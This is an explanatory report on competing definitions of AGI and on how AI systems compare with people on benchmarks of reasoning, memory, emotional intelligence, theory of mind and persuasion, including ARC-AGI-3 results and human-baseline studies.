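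A system reaches a level of AGI if it meets the standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what proportion the system must pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either. These choices could easily change a verdict. If the nine cleaning tasks that the system failed are the only physical ones in the town, it passes 23 of the other 31, or 74%. That is "most" in the ordinary sense, but it falls short of the 90% that the researchers give as an example of a possible rule.

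*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making generality explicit. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that no settled procedure exists for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks. The 2026 paper on jaggedness describes a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capabilities. This adds some ambiguity, because a floor is strictly set by the weakest ability, while the original grid allowed failure on a minority of tasks.

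Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the two-way split. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasters need to know how general a system is to judge its likely impact. Their scale has five levels above zero:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
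3. It works across several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go program AlphaGo at level 1, Waymo's self-driving cars at level 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at level 3. Level 3 is wide enough to include both Sonnet, which could operate a browser and other software, and the older chatbot, which could only write replies. Separating the two would require a list of domains and a count of how many each system had mastered, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't provide.

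A higher level of generality also doesn't necessarily mean that a system covers more jobs. A self-driving car is at level 2, but it does the main task of a taxi driver. In a town where many workers drive taxis, it could have greater breadth, weighted by workers, than a chatbot at level 3.

### Economic definitions and Replacement AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Economically valuable" suggests weighting by wages or something similar, and "most" suggests more than half. In the town, the system would narrowly miss this standard under the defining-task rule, with 49% of pay. Under the more-than-half rule, it would meet the standard if the radiologist's task list had 13 entries instead of ten.

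The charter's definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that physical work doesn't count, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They place OpenAI's threshold at roughly Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent, the level they think best matches most earlier definitions. They also object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. Like Nilsson, they would judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

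Another difficulty is that AI can change wages. Suppose the system reads scans so well that radiologists' pay falls from $350,000 to $100,000. The system's share of the town's pay under the defining-task rule would then drop from 49% to 23%, because the work it can do now pays less. Testers can avoid this by fixing wages at their level in some base year. But weighting by wages still leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

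Some economic definitions of AGI count profit instead of work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. A program good at trading shares might pass this test without being able to do any other job.

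Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult. They say this describes human-level AI rather than economy-level AI, which would need the specialised know-how of a whole workforce. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks more effectively and affordably than people, making human labour economically obsolete. They include physical tasks in Replacement AI but exclude them from AGI because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of "its actuators or sensors".

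The distinction is useful because an AI might have the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult and still do few of the town's jobs at first. Such an adult, newly arrived in the town, could clean offices and might learn customer service in a few weeks, but would need years of training to read scans. Even after learning all the jobs, the AI might cost more than the workers or lack the body needed for cleaning. A breadth score should therefore specify whether "can do" means now or after training.

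### Mollick's test of computer work

When Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, he defined AGI more narrowly, as an AI that matches most human experts on "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer" (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). If experts are roughly the same people as "skilled adults", this is close to Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid. He acknowledges that his definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, since using a computer is only one of many tasks in them.

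Mollick concluded that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". It programmed six games for a small keyboard that had no public instructions for doing so. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to plan a service for equipment sales reps. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, and he doubted that it could do so consistently on its own. Fable also built a website based on a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless, and Fable didn't detect this until he complained.

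One expert chose and judged these projects without a human baseline, so they can't establish what share of computer tasks Fable can do. They are better evidence about the kind of failure that remains. The first version of the Auden site was accurate and complete, so it would probably have passed a checklist.

### Physical and face-to-face jobs

Leaving out physical work can greatly change a breadth score. If a tester deletes the nine physical tasks from the cleaner's list, only ordering supplies is left. The system passes that task, so under the all-tasks rule it counts as able to do the cleaner's job, and its score rises from 2% to 62% of the town's workers. If the tester instead drops cleaning altogether, the score is 5% of the 400 workers who remain. Dropping the occupation is much less misleading, as long as the tester reports that 600 workers were excluded.

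Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence requires a body. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that intelligence does not require one. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They add that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. A practical reason to leave out physical tasks is that they may measure a robot's hardware instead, since a robot that drops plates may have a good plan but a bad gripper.

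The best counterargument is that controlling a body is itself mental work. Daniel Story made a similar argument in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He pointed out that Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If motor control is one of the core human cognitive abilities, the alien may be intelligent but doesn't meet that definition. Burnell and colleagues do include motor movements in their taxonomy, under generation. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* goes further and argues that any complete definition must cover problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food.

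The Hawking example shows that a person can lose most movement and remain brilliant, but not that a system that has never handled an engine could work out how to free a rusted bolt. Morris and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They allow that some cognitive tasks may depend on knowledge that a system can gain only through a body.

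The case for leaving out face-to-face jobs is much weaker. Reading people and responding to them is cognitive work, and a marriage counsellor can do most of it by video, so an AI system could be tested on it without a robot. The main difficulty is that clients may dislike talking to a machine, so a poor result could reflect their attitude as well as the system's ability. The results would need careful interpretation, but a test without these jobs would miss much of human social ability.

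For physical jobs, testers could partly separate cognitive from physical ability by having an untrained helper carry out the system's instructions. For example, a helper wearing a camera could try to repair a car. If the car then ran, the system would deserve credit for the diagnosis and the plan, though the helper would have supplied the grip and the sense of touch.

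## Tests of reasoning, memory and learning taken by people and AI systems

If an untrained helper repairs a car by following an AI system's instructions, the system does the thinking. Psychologists usually study thinking more directly, with tasks that need little physical skill, and researchers can give many of the same tasks to AI systems. By late 2026, these tests had produced strong evidence about some kinds of reasoning and much weaker evidence about lasting memory. Researchers had many new tests of attention, self-monitoring and planning, but few human scores to compare with the AI systems' results.

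### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, divides the challenge into exploring the game, building a model of its rules, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy and introduces a rule or two, which later levels combine with other rules.

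The foundation scores each level by comparing the number of moves that the AI system needed with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50, the most the testers allow, scores 4%. Later levels count more, unfinished levels score zero, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating people. Thinking time between moves does not affect the score.

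To set the baseline, the foundation brought 458 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received no more information than the AI systems did. The foundation included a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it.

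ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which is true but doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The private games, which count for the official scores, are harder.

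At launch in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. momom2, a commenter on an AI forum, called the contrast between people's 100% and AI's under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen a method that guaranteed the result. The complaint is fair about the 100%, because the foundation discarded games that people couldn't solve and took its baseline only from those who succeeded. But the gap was real, since a system could have scored about 0.5% just by finishing the first level of four out of 55 five-level games as efficiently as a person.

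The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. The comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026.

Astra scored its 99.9% on 55 games that the foundation keeps from the public but has to run through developers' servers. It used a harness that preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions. The run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In another run, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6%. It needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

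ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concluded that Astra had matched and surpassed people in the efficiency of its moves. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It also described how Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. However, the foundation did not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the real world is much more complex and open-ended.

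This reading seems reasonable, and momom2's criticism makes Astra's result more impressive, because the people it beat were the ones who had succeeded. A new receptionist also has to learn unfamiliar rules, but callers may react differently to the same words, and nobody tells the receptionist when they have succeeded.

### Expert questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for people who can search the web. The test's designers found that people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject answered about 65% of a larger version correctly. OpenAI reported 96.0% for Astra and 92.6% to 95.3% for the five other models in its table, so the test is now of little use for comparing the leading models.

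Humanity's Last Exam is a harder alternative, with questions from so many specialisms that no single person could serve as the baseline. In OpenAI's September table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Claude Opus 5 beat Astra on this exam, with 63.6%, but scored less than a third as much on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is rough because the tools and harnesses differed, but it is a reason not to treat "reasoning" as a single ability in machines. The exam depends heavily on specialist knowledge and finding information, while the ARC-AGI-3 games were designed to make both almost useless.

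### Three kinds of memory

Clinical intelligence tests often measure working memory by having someone repeat a string of digits. Most adults manage about seven. A language model can copy thousands because the digits stay in its context window, so developers use harder tests. In OpenAI's test, the model must reproduce its reply to one of eight nearly identical requests hidden in a long conversation. In conversations of 500,000 to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words), Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. OpenAI gives no human score, but few people could do this without notes, because they would have to search several novels' worth of text.

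Stored knowledge is a second kind of memory. A model acquires it during training, when developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In 2025, GPT-5 could already recall far more facts than most people, though it also gave made-up answers.

GPT-5 got no points for the third kind, lasting storage of new experience, in the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers normally don't change a model's weights after release, so a conversation changes only what is in the context window. If a tester shows GPT-5 fifteen words and asks for them two days later in a new session, the words are in neither the context window nor the weights. With outside tools switched off, GPT-5 had no way to keep the words between sessions, so a better prompt would not have raised its score.

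By 2026, some systems had a built-in way to save notes. In Codex, OpenAI's software for programming work, earlier models summarised a long session whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. An experimental feature for Astra lets the system keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything it didn't write down.

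With notes like these, a system could easily pass the word-list test by writing down all fifteen words, and so could a person with a notebook. It is much harder to remember useful things from weeks of work without knowing in advance which will matter. A fair test would give people and AI systems the same material over several weeks, let both keep notes, and then ask them unexpected questions. OpenAI's launch results include no test like this, so they can't show whether the new feature gives Astra anything like a human employee's memory of last month.

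ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence of how much a system benefits from keeping its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its replies. The other also preserved its private reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
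| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than on the highest setting without it. On games it solved with both harnesses, it also used about half as many tokens when it kept its reasoning. These scores concern memory within a single game, so they don't show that Astra can retain something for days, but they suggest that the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

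### DeepMind's competition for new tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of learning. Burnell and colleagues ran their 2026 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to get broader tests of learning, as well as tests of attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions and social cognition. The competition offered four grand prizes of $25,000 and another $100,000 for the best entries in each category.

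One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test by the company Eros GenAI of whether a model recognises its own uncertainty. Commenters on the forum Hacker News accused another grand-prize winner of submitting AI-generated work, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the software-tools site nocode.tech. The article gives little evidence beyond the commenters' impressions. An AI-written entry could still contain a good test, but the dispute is a reason to judge the entries by their data instead of their prizes.

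Turn Bench won the prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, describes eight simple games, each with 100 scenarios. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so playing well may require abandoning the original plan. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. Its output described the decision as "a critical mistake", but it continued building the farm.

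In Turn Bench's battle games, the player has three creatures and must discover which does well against each opponent. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, found the best match on its third turn but then kept rechecking the worse ones. It settled on the best match only around turn 13, just as the game reversed which creatures were effective, and it did not explore again. The designer sees this as a failure of both working memory and flexibility.

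Five human testers found the battle games quite trivial. Five testers are enough to show that the instructions made sense, but far too few to place a model at a human percentile. These two mistakes also came from small models, so they are poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

Another idea in the same post is to measure a model's confidence by making it bet, because its stated confidence might not affect what it does. Suppose the model can decline to answer at no cost, or answer and win $1 if it is right but lose $4 if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 4(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. If the model is trying to maximise its average winnings and it answers, it is acting as though it is more than 80% sure. The tester can then check how often its answers are right.

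Other entrants covered more models or more abilities. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 100 metacognition items. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58 and the worst scored 0.30, but the leaderboard has no human score to compare them with. *ExProf-Bench*, by an entrant known as gedp, tested 33 models on 150 items about executive control and marked the answers with fixed programs rather than relying on another AI model's judgement. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test where models draw up shift schedules. A computer can calculate the best possible schedule, so the test has a clear standard even without a human sample, though that standard is stricter than human performance.

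*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers all five faculties, including 98 items for learning, 90 for metacognition, 60 for attention and 88 for executive functions. Every item includes questions that test how well the model monitors its own performance, so researchers can check whether a model that judges itself well when learning also does so when it has to ignore distractions. The designers published their plans for the main tasks in advance and added a further task, with explicit payoffs, during the competition.

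*AwarenessBench* (2026), another test of metacognition, uses 200 questions to measure whether a model can track its own reasoning. A model might solve a problem correctly but misidentify which of the stated conditions were relevant to the solution. It would get full marks on an ordinary test, but on AwarenessBench the mistake counts as a sign of poor self-monitoring. This distinction is useful in work such as auditing, where people have to justify their conclusions.

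The competition made a good start on addressing the shortage of tests. But DeepMind's plan also requires a representative sample of adults to complete the same tasks, and the entries described here mostly compared models with each other.

### Tests that assume a human test-taker

Ernest Davis objects that tests designed for people leave out whatever nearly every person can do. This can make scores misleading, as with the digit test. A person needs sustained attention to repeat a long string of digits, so the score also indicates how well the person can follow complicated instructions. A language model can copy the digits without keeping track of anything complicated, so its perfect score, though accurate, is not evidence that it can follow such instructions.

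The same problem can make a machine look worse than it is. People see shapes without effort, so designers of visual reasoning puzzles rarely need to worry that someone will fail because of poor perception. Khoja and Hiscott, for example, found that models did much better on Raven's puzzles when testers described the pictures in words.

Researchers disagree about whether ARC-AGI-3 has this flaw. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. It reports that Sarbloh, a system that combines an open model with a hand-built program for interpreting the grid, scored 16.53 on the foundation's fully private games. The foundation's paper argues that perception isn't what limits leading models. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built for such games, although it received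 the game in the same format both times. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could get enough information from the grid in that game, but the harness may have told it what to look for.

Another problem is contamination, where a model's training data includes material from the test. In the earlier tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, which AI models receive as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those colours were correct, but the prompt had not mentioned the colour code or named the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC material.

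Keeping the official questions private didn't fully solve the problem, because they were too similar to the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful solutions. After millions of puzzles, the model has practiced on many that closely resemble the private ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. Astra's scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore hard to interpret.

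### Whether better tests answer the objection

Some test makers write new questions and keep them secret. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* goes further by not naming the game it uses. Models must find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game.

Keeping the games secret is a good defence against memorised answers, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says the settings it changed for Astra's run were not specific to the test, but that statement covers only the harness. If practice on other games helps a model learn new ones, the model has gained a real ability, though perhaps one that applies only to games. People also come to the test with years of practice at games and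 puzzles.

Keeping the test items secret also does not address Davis's objection, because a model can copy a new string of digits as easily as one it has seen before.

Varying the format is a better answer to Davis. If a system solves the same problems equally well in words, in pictures and on larger grids, its score is less likely to depend on one hidden advantage or handicap. Large gaps between formats show testers where to look for one. Turn Bench's designer suggests trying several prompts and reporting the range of results, because the score from any single prompt depends on both what the model can do and how well the prompt draws it out.

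Testers then have to choose which result to report. The best result is probably the fairest estimate of what a system can do under good conditions. An employer may care more about the average or worst result, since customers won't phrase their requests to suit the model.

The third reply is to give the same tasks to a well-chosen group of people, as Burnell and colleagues propose. *CogBattery* (2026) also compares language models with human results on cognitive tasks, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to do so on a large scale in *CogGym*. With a human sample, researchers don't have to guess what people can do, and they can discover that a test is harder than it looks. The records of 342 human attempts at ARC-AGI-3 make that test much harder to misunderstand.

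However, people and machines are difficult to test under the same conditions. The human players of ARC-AGI-3 remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, which Astra could do only with the second harness, so its 99.9% is the fairer comparison in that respect. But Astra could keep written notes with either harness, while the people had no scratch pad.

Even if people and AI systems took a test under perfectly matched conditions, the results would show only who did better on that test. Researchers need data from AI systems to determine whether an AI system's score indicates anything about its performance on other tasks. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* points out that decades of research link people's test scores with professional success, while little such research exists for language models. For example, an employer who knows that Astra can master a new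 game in half the usual number of moves still can't tell how quickly it would learn the rules of a new office.

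## Tests of emotion and social understanding

Many office rules are social and unwritten. A new employee has to notice that a colleague is annoyed, work out why, and decide what to say. Psychologists call these abilities emotional intelligence. They test separately whether someone can recognise an emotion from a face, a voice or words, identify its probable cause, and choose a response that helps manage it, whether the emotion is their own or someone else's.

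A high score on an emotion test doesn't show whether an AI system has feelings. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* notes that AI is forcing psychologists to clarify what they mean by empathy, which can be understanding someone, sharing their emotion, or helping them feel heard. An AI system could understand someone and help them feel heard without sharing their emotion.

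Different jobs need different mixtures of these parts. A nurse may have to see from a patient's face that he is in more pain than he admits, then calm him before a procedure. A salesperson has to guess whether the price or the product is making a customer hesitate, and stay cheerful after twenty refusals. A teacher has to tell boredom from confusion in thirty pupils at once, and work with the same pupils day after day. It is less clear that any of these workers has to feel emotion. Patients may want a nurse to care about them, but a nurse too exhausted to feel much can still do most of the job well.

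### Five written tests

For *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five established tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each item describes a situation in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers. In one, a colleague you like has lost his job and starts crying as he tells you that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening for a while and risking being late, cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee, and suggesting that you start the handover at once.

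Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. Schlegel and colleagues compared the averages with the human scores that the tests' designers had published.

| What the test covers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action for someone in a bad situation | 52% | 78% |
| Naming a likely emotion or its cause | 60% | 78% |
| Identifying two mixed or successive emotions | 67% | 85% |
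| Managing one's own feelings at work | 56% | 86% |
| Handling a colleague's or client's feelings | 45% | 75% |
| **Average** | **56%** | **81%** |

The human baseline is rather weak. Most of the participants were university students, and their average age on three of the tests was about 22. Later in the same research, 467 British and American adults took the original tests, two of them shortened, and averaged 62%. That reduces the models' lead from 25 points to 19, which is still large. The models may also have seen test items in training, since the full item lists for three of the tests are online. But the lead was bigger on the two workplace tests, and the items for one of those are under copyright, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of the lead.

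A more serious problem is that the designers took the correct answers from expert opinion or psychological theory, and models were trained on a great deal of both. The workplace tests also ask what the test-taker would think or do. Honest people may lose points for admitting that they would blame themselves or avoid the conversation, whereas a model has no workplace conflicts of its own to draw on. The scores therefore partly compare people's habits with models' knowledge of what people ought to do. Schlegel and colleagues argue, in the models' favour, that tiredness and mood often keep people from doing their best.

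Employers use tests of this general kind. Britain's health service shortlists doctors for several specialties partly with a written test on professional dilemmas. *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that candidates increasingly use chatbots to prepare for it. Davis's objection to tests designed for people applies here too, because a written question can tell the model that a colleague is crying, whereas a doctor at work would have to notice it.

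Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests. It produced 105 scenarios, and human raters judged 88% of them not to be close copies of any original. The 467 adults took both versions and averaged 62% on the old items and 63% on the new ones. These averages were close because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. Scores on one test rose from 69% to 93%, which made the new version too easy to distinguish well between test-takers, while scores on another fell from 68% to 47%. The researchers concluded that the model is useful for drafting items but that test designers still need to try them out on people.

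### Knowing the emotion and replying well

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge about emotions separately from the ability to talk to someone who is feeling them. The researchers wrote 480 items in both English and Chinese and gave them to nine models from 2025. Some items had a correct answer, such as which emotion a person was feeling. For others, the models had to reply to someone in distress, and the researchers ranked the models by comparing their replies in pairs.

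GPT-5 was one of the two best models on the items with correct answers, scoring 63% in Chinese and 54% in English. Its replies ranked last of the nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored well below GPT-5 on the items with correct answers but had the best English replies, and it won nearly 99% of its direct English comparisons with GPT-5, excluding draws. In one scenario, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. This approach had some value, because GPT-5 ranked second in English for helping people regulate their emotions, though it ranked last for sounding natural.

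The models also did badly on items where people concealed their emotions, and none got more than 38% of these right in English. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the junior colleague asks whether the senior employee has specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior colleague felt hurt, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction.

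Lv and colleagues report no human scores for these items, so GPT-5's low rank doesn't show that it comforts people worse than a person would. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a Northwestern University working paper, notes that when judges don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the replies they read, they often find the AI's more empathic. Models also identify empathy in written conversations almost as well as experts and better than the average person, according to *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026).

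### What Maxi believes

Comforting or teaching someone is easier if you know what they believe. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend "theory of mind", and the classic test of it is a false-belief question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the story of Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is away, someone moves it to a green one, and the question is where Maxi will look for it.

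Maxi will look for the chocolate in the blue cupboard, where he left it, because he doesn't know that it was moved to the green one. To answer correctly, a child has to separate what Maxi believes from what the child knows, which most children learn to do between the ages of four and six. But the question has appeared in many books and articles, so a language model might have learned only that the answer to such stories is the first location. Testers can check for this by changing the story so that Maxi watches through the window while someone moves the chocolate. He now knows where it is, so the correct answer is the green cupboard, but a system that has only learned the pattern will still answer "blue".

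In 2023, Ullman altered standard stories used to test whether a model can recognise a person's false belief. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered correctly on many of the original stories but failed when a change removed the false belief.

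Strachan and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of AI models with people in 2024. They tested three models, in 15 sessions each, and 1,907 people on false beliefs, irony, hints, strange stories and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human level on everything except faux pas, according to the summary in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 also matched adults on nested beliefs, such as what I think that you believe that she knows, and did better than the adults at six levels of nesting.

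These results are for models that are now old, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes leading models' performance on such tests as brittle when testers make simple changes. It also describes evidence that models do more than memorise the stories. Researchers could read the main character's belief from the internal activity of two small models, separately from the true state of the world. When they altered that activity, the models' answers changed, including on tasks the researchers hadn't used to identify it.

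In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether this machinery is specific to minds. They found parts of a 14-billion-parameter open model that respond when a description no longer matches the current state of the world. Those parts responded similarly when the outdated description was a photograph, which has no beliefs, and even in tasks without natural language. The model seems to solve Maxi's problem largely with a general method for detecting mismatches, though it may also have some machinery for beliefs. A general method isn't necessarily worse, because it could handle a new story that a memorised answer wouldn't fit, provided the model tracks who saw what.

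### Acting on other people's beliefs

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a test-taker can answer the Maxi question with a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. The paper distinguishes predicting behaviour from understanding beliefs well enough to change them. A teacher needs to understand a pupil's beliefs this well to correct a misunderstanding.

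In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked the test-taker to create a particular belief in a character, rather than infer what the character believes as in a standard false-belief question. The test-taker did this by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, the goal might be for Liam to believe Ava is in the break room when she isn't. One solution is to bring Liam in while Ava is there, send him out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

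GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat people. Its results varied more than people's did across settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, although the underlying problems were the same. The human baseline was 40 people recruited online who had first passed two easy versions. They used a click-and-drag display, while the models used text commands.

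Slater and colleagues also asked the models ordinary questions about the same situations. On false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times higher when it answered questions than when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. Written tests therefore greatly overstate how well some models can act on their understanding, though this may be less true of newer models.

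*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which the player has to outguess an opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The computer learns from the player's choices, so a good player has to think about what the employer expects. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human result. Without this instruction, GPT-5 matched people, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it did better than they did by adapting to opponents of different skill.

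However, the conditions favoured the models. People had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models received the history of play in each prompt. The games also reduce social understanding to guessing between two or three moves. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) raises the wider concern that better scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks may bring little benefit when a model talks to people.

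### Persuasion as a live test

Researchers have tested persuasion, a social task, on thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 conversations in which a human or an AI tried to change a participant's mind. Participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A computer then matched them at random with a human persuader or an AI, without revealing which. They exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes, and the participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

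The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
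| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

No human persuader did reliably better than the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

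Another experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.

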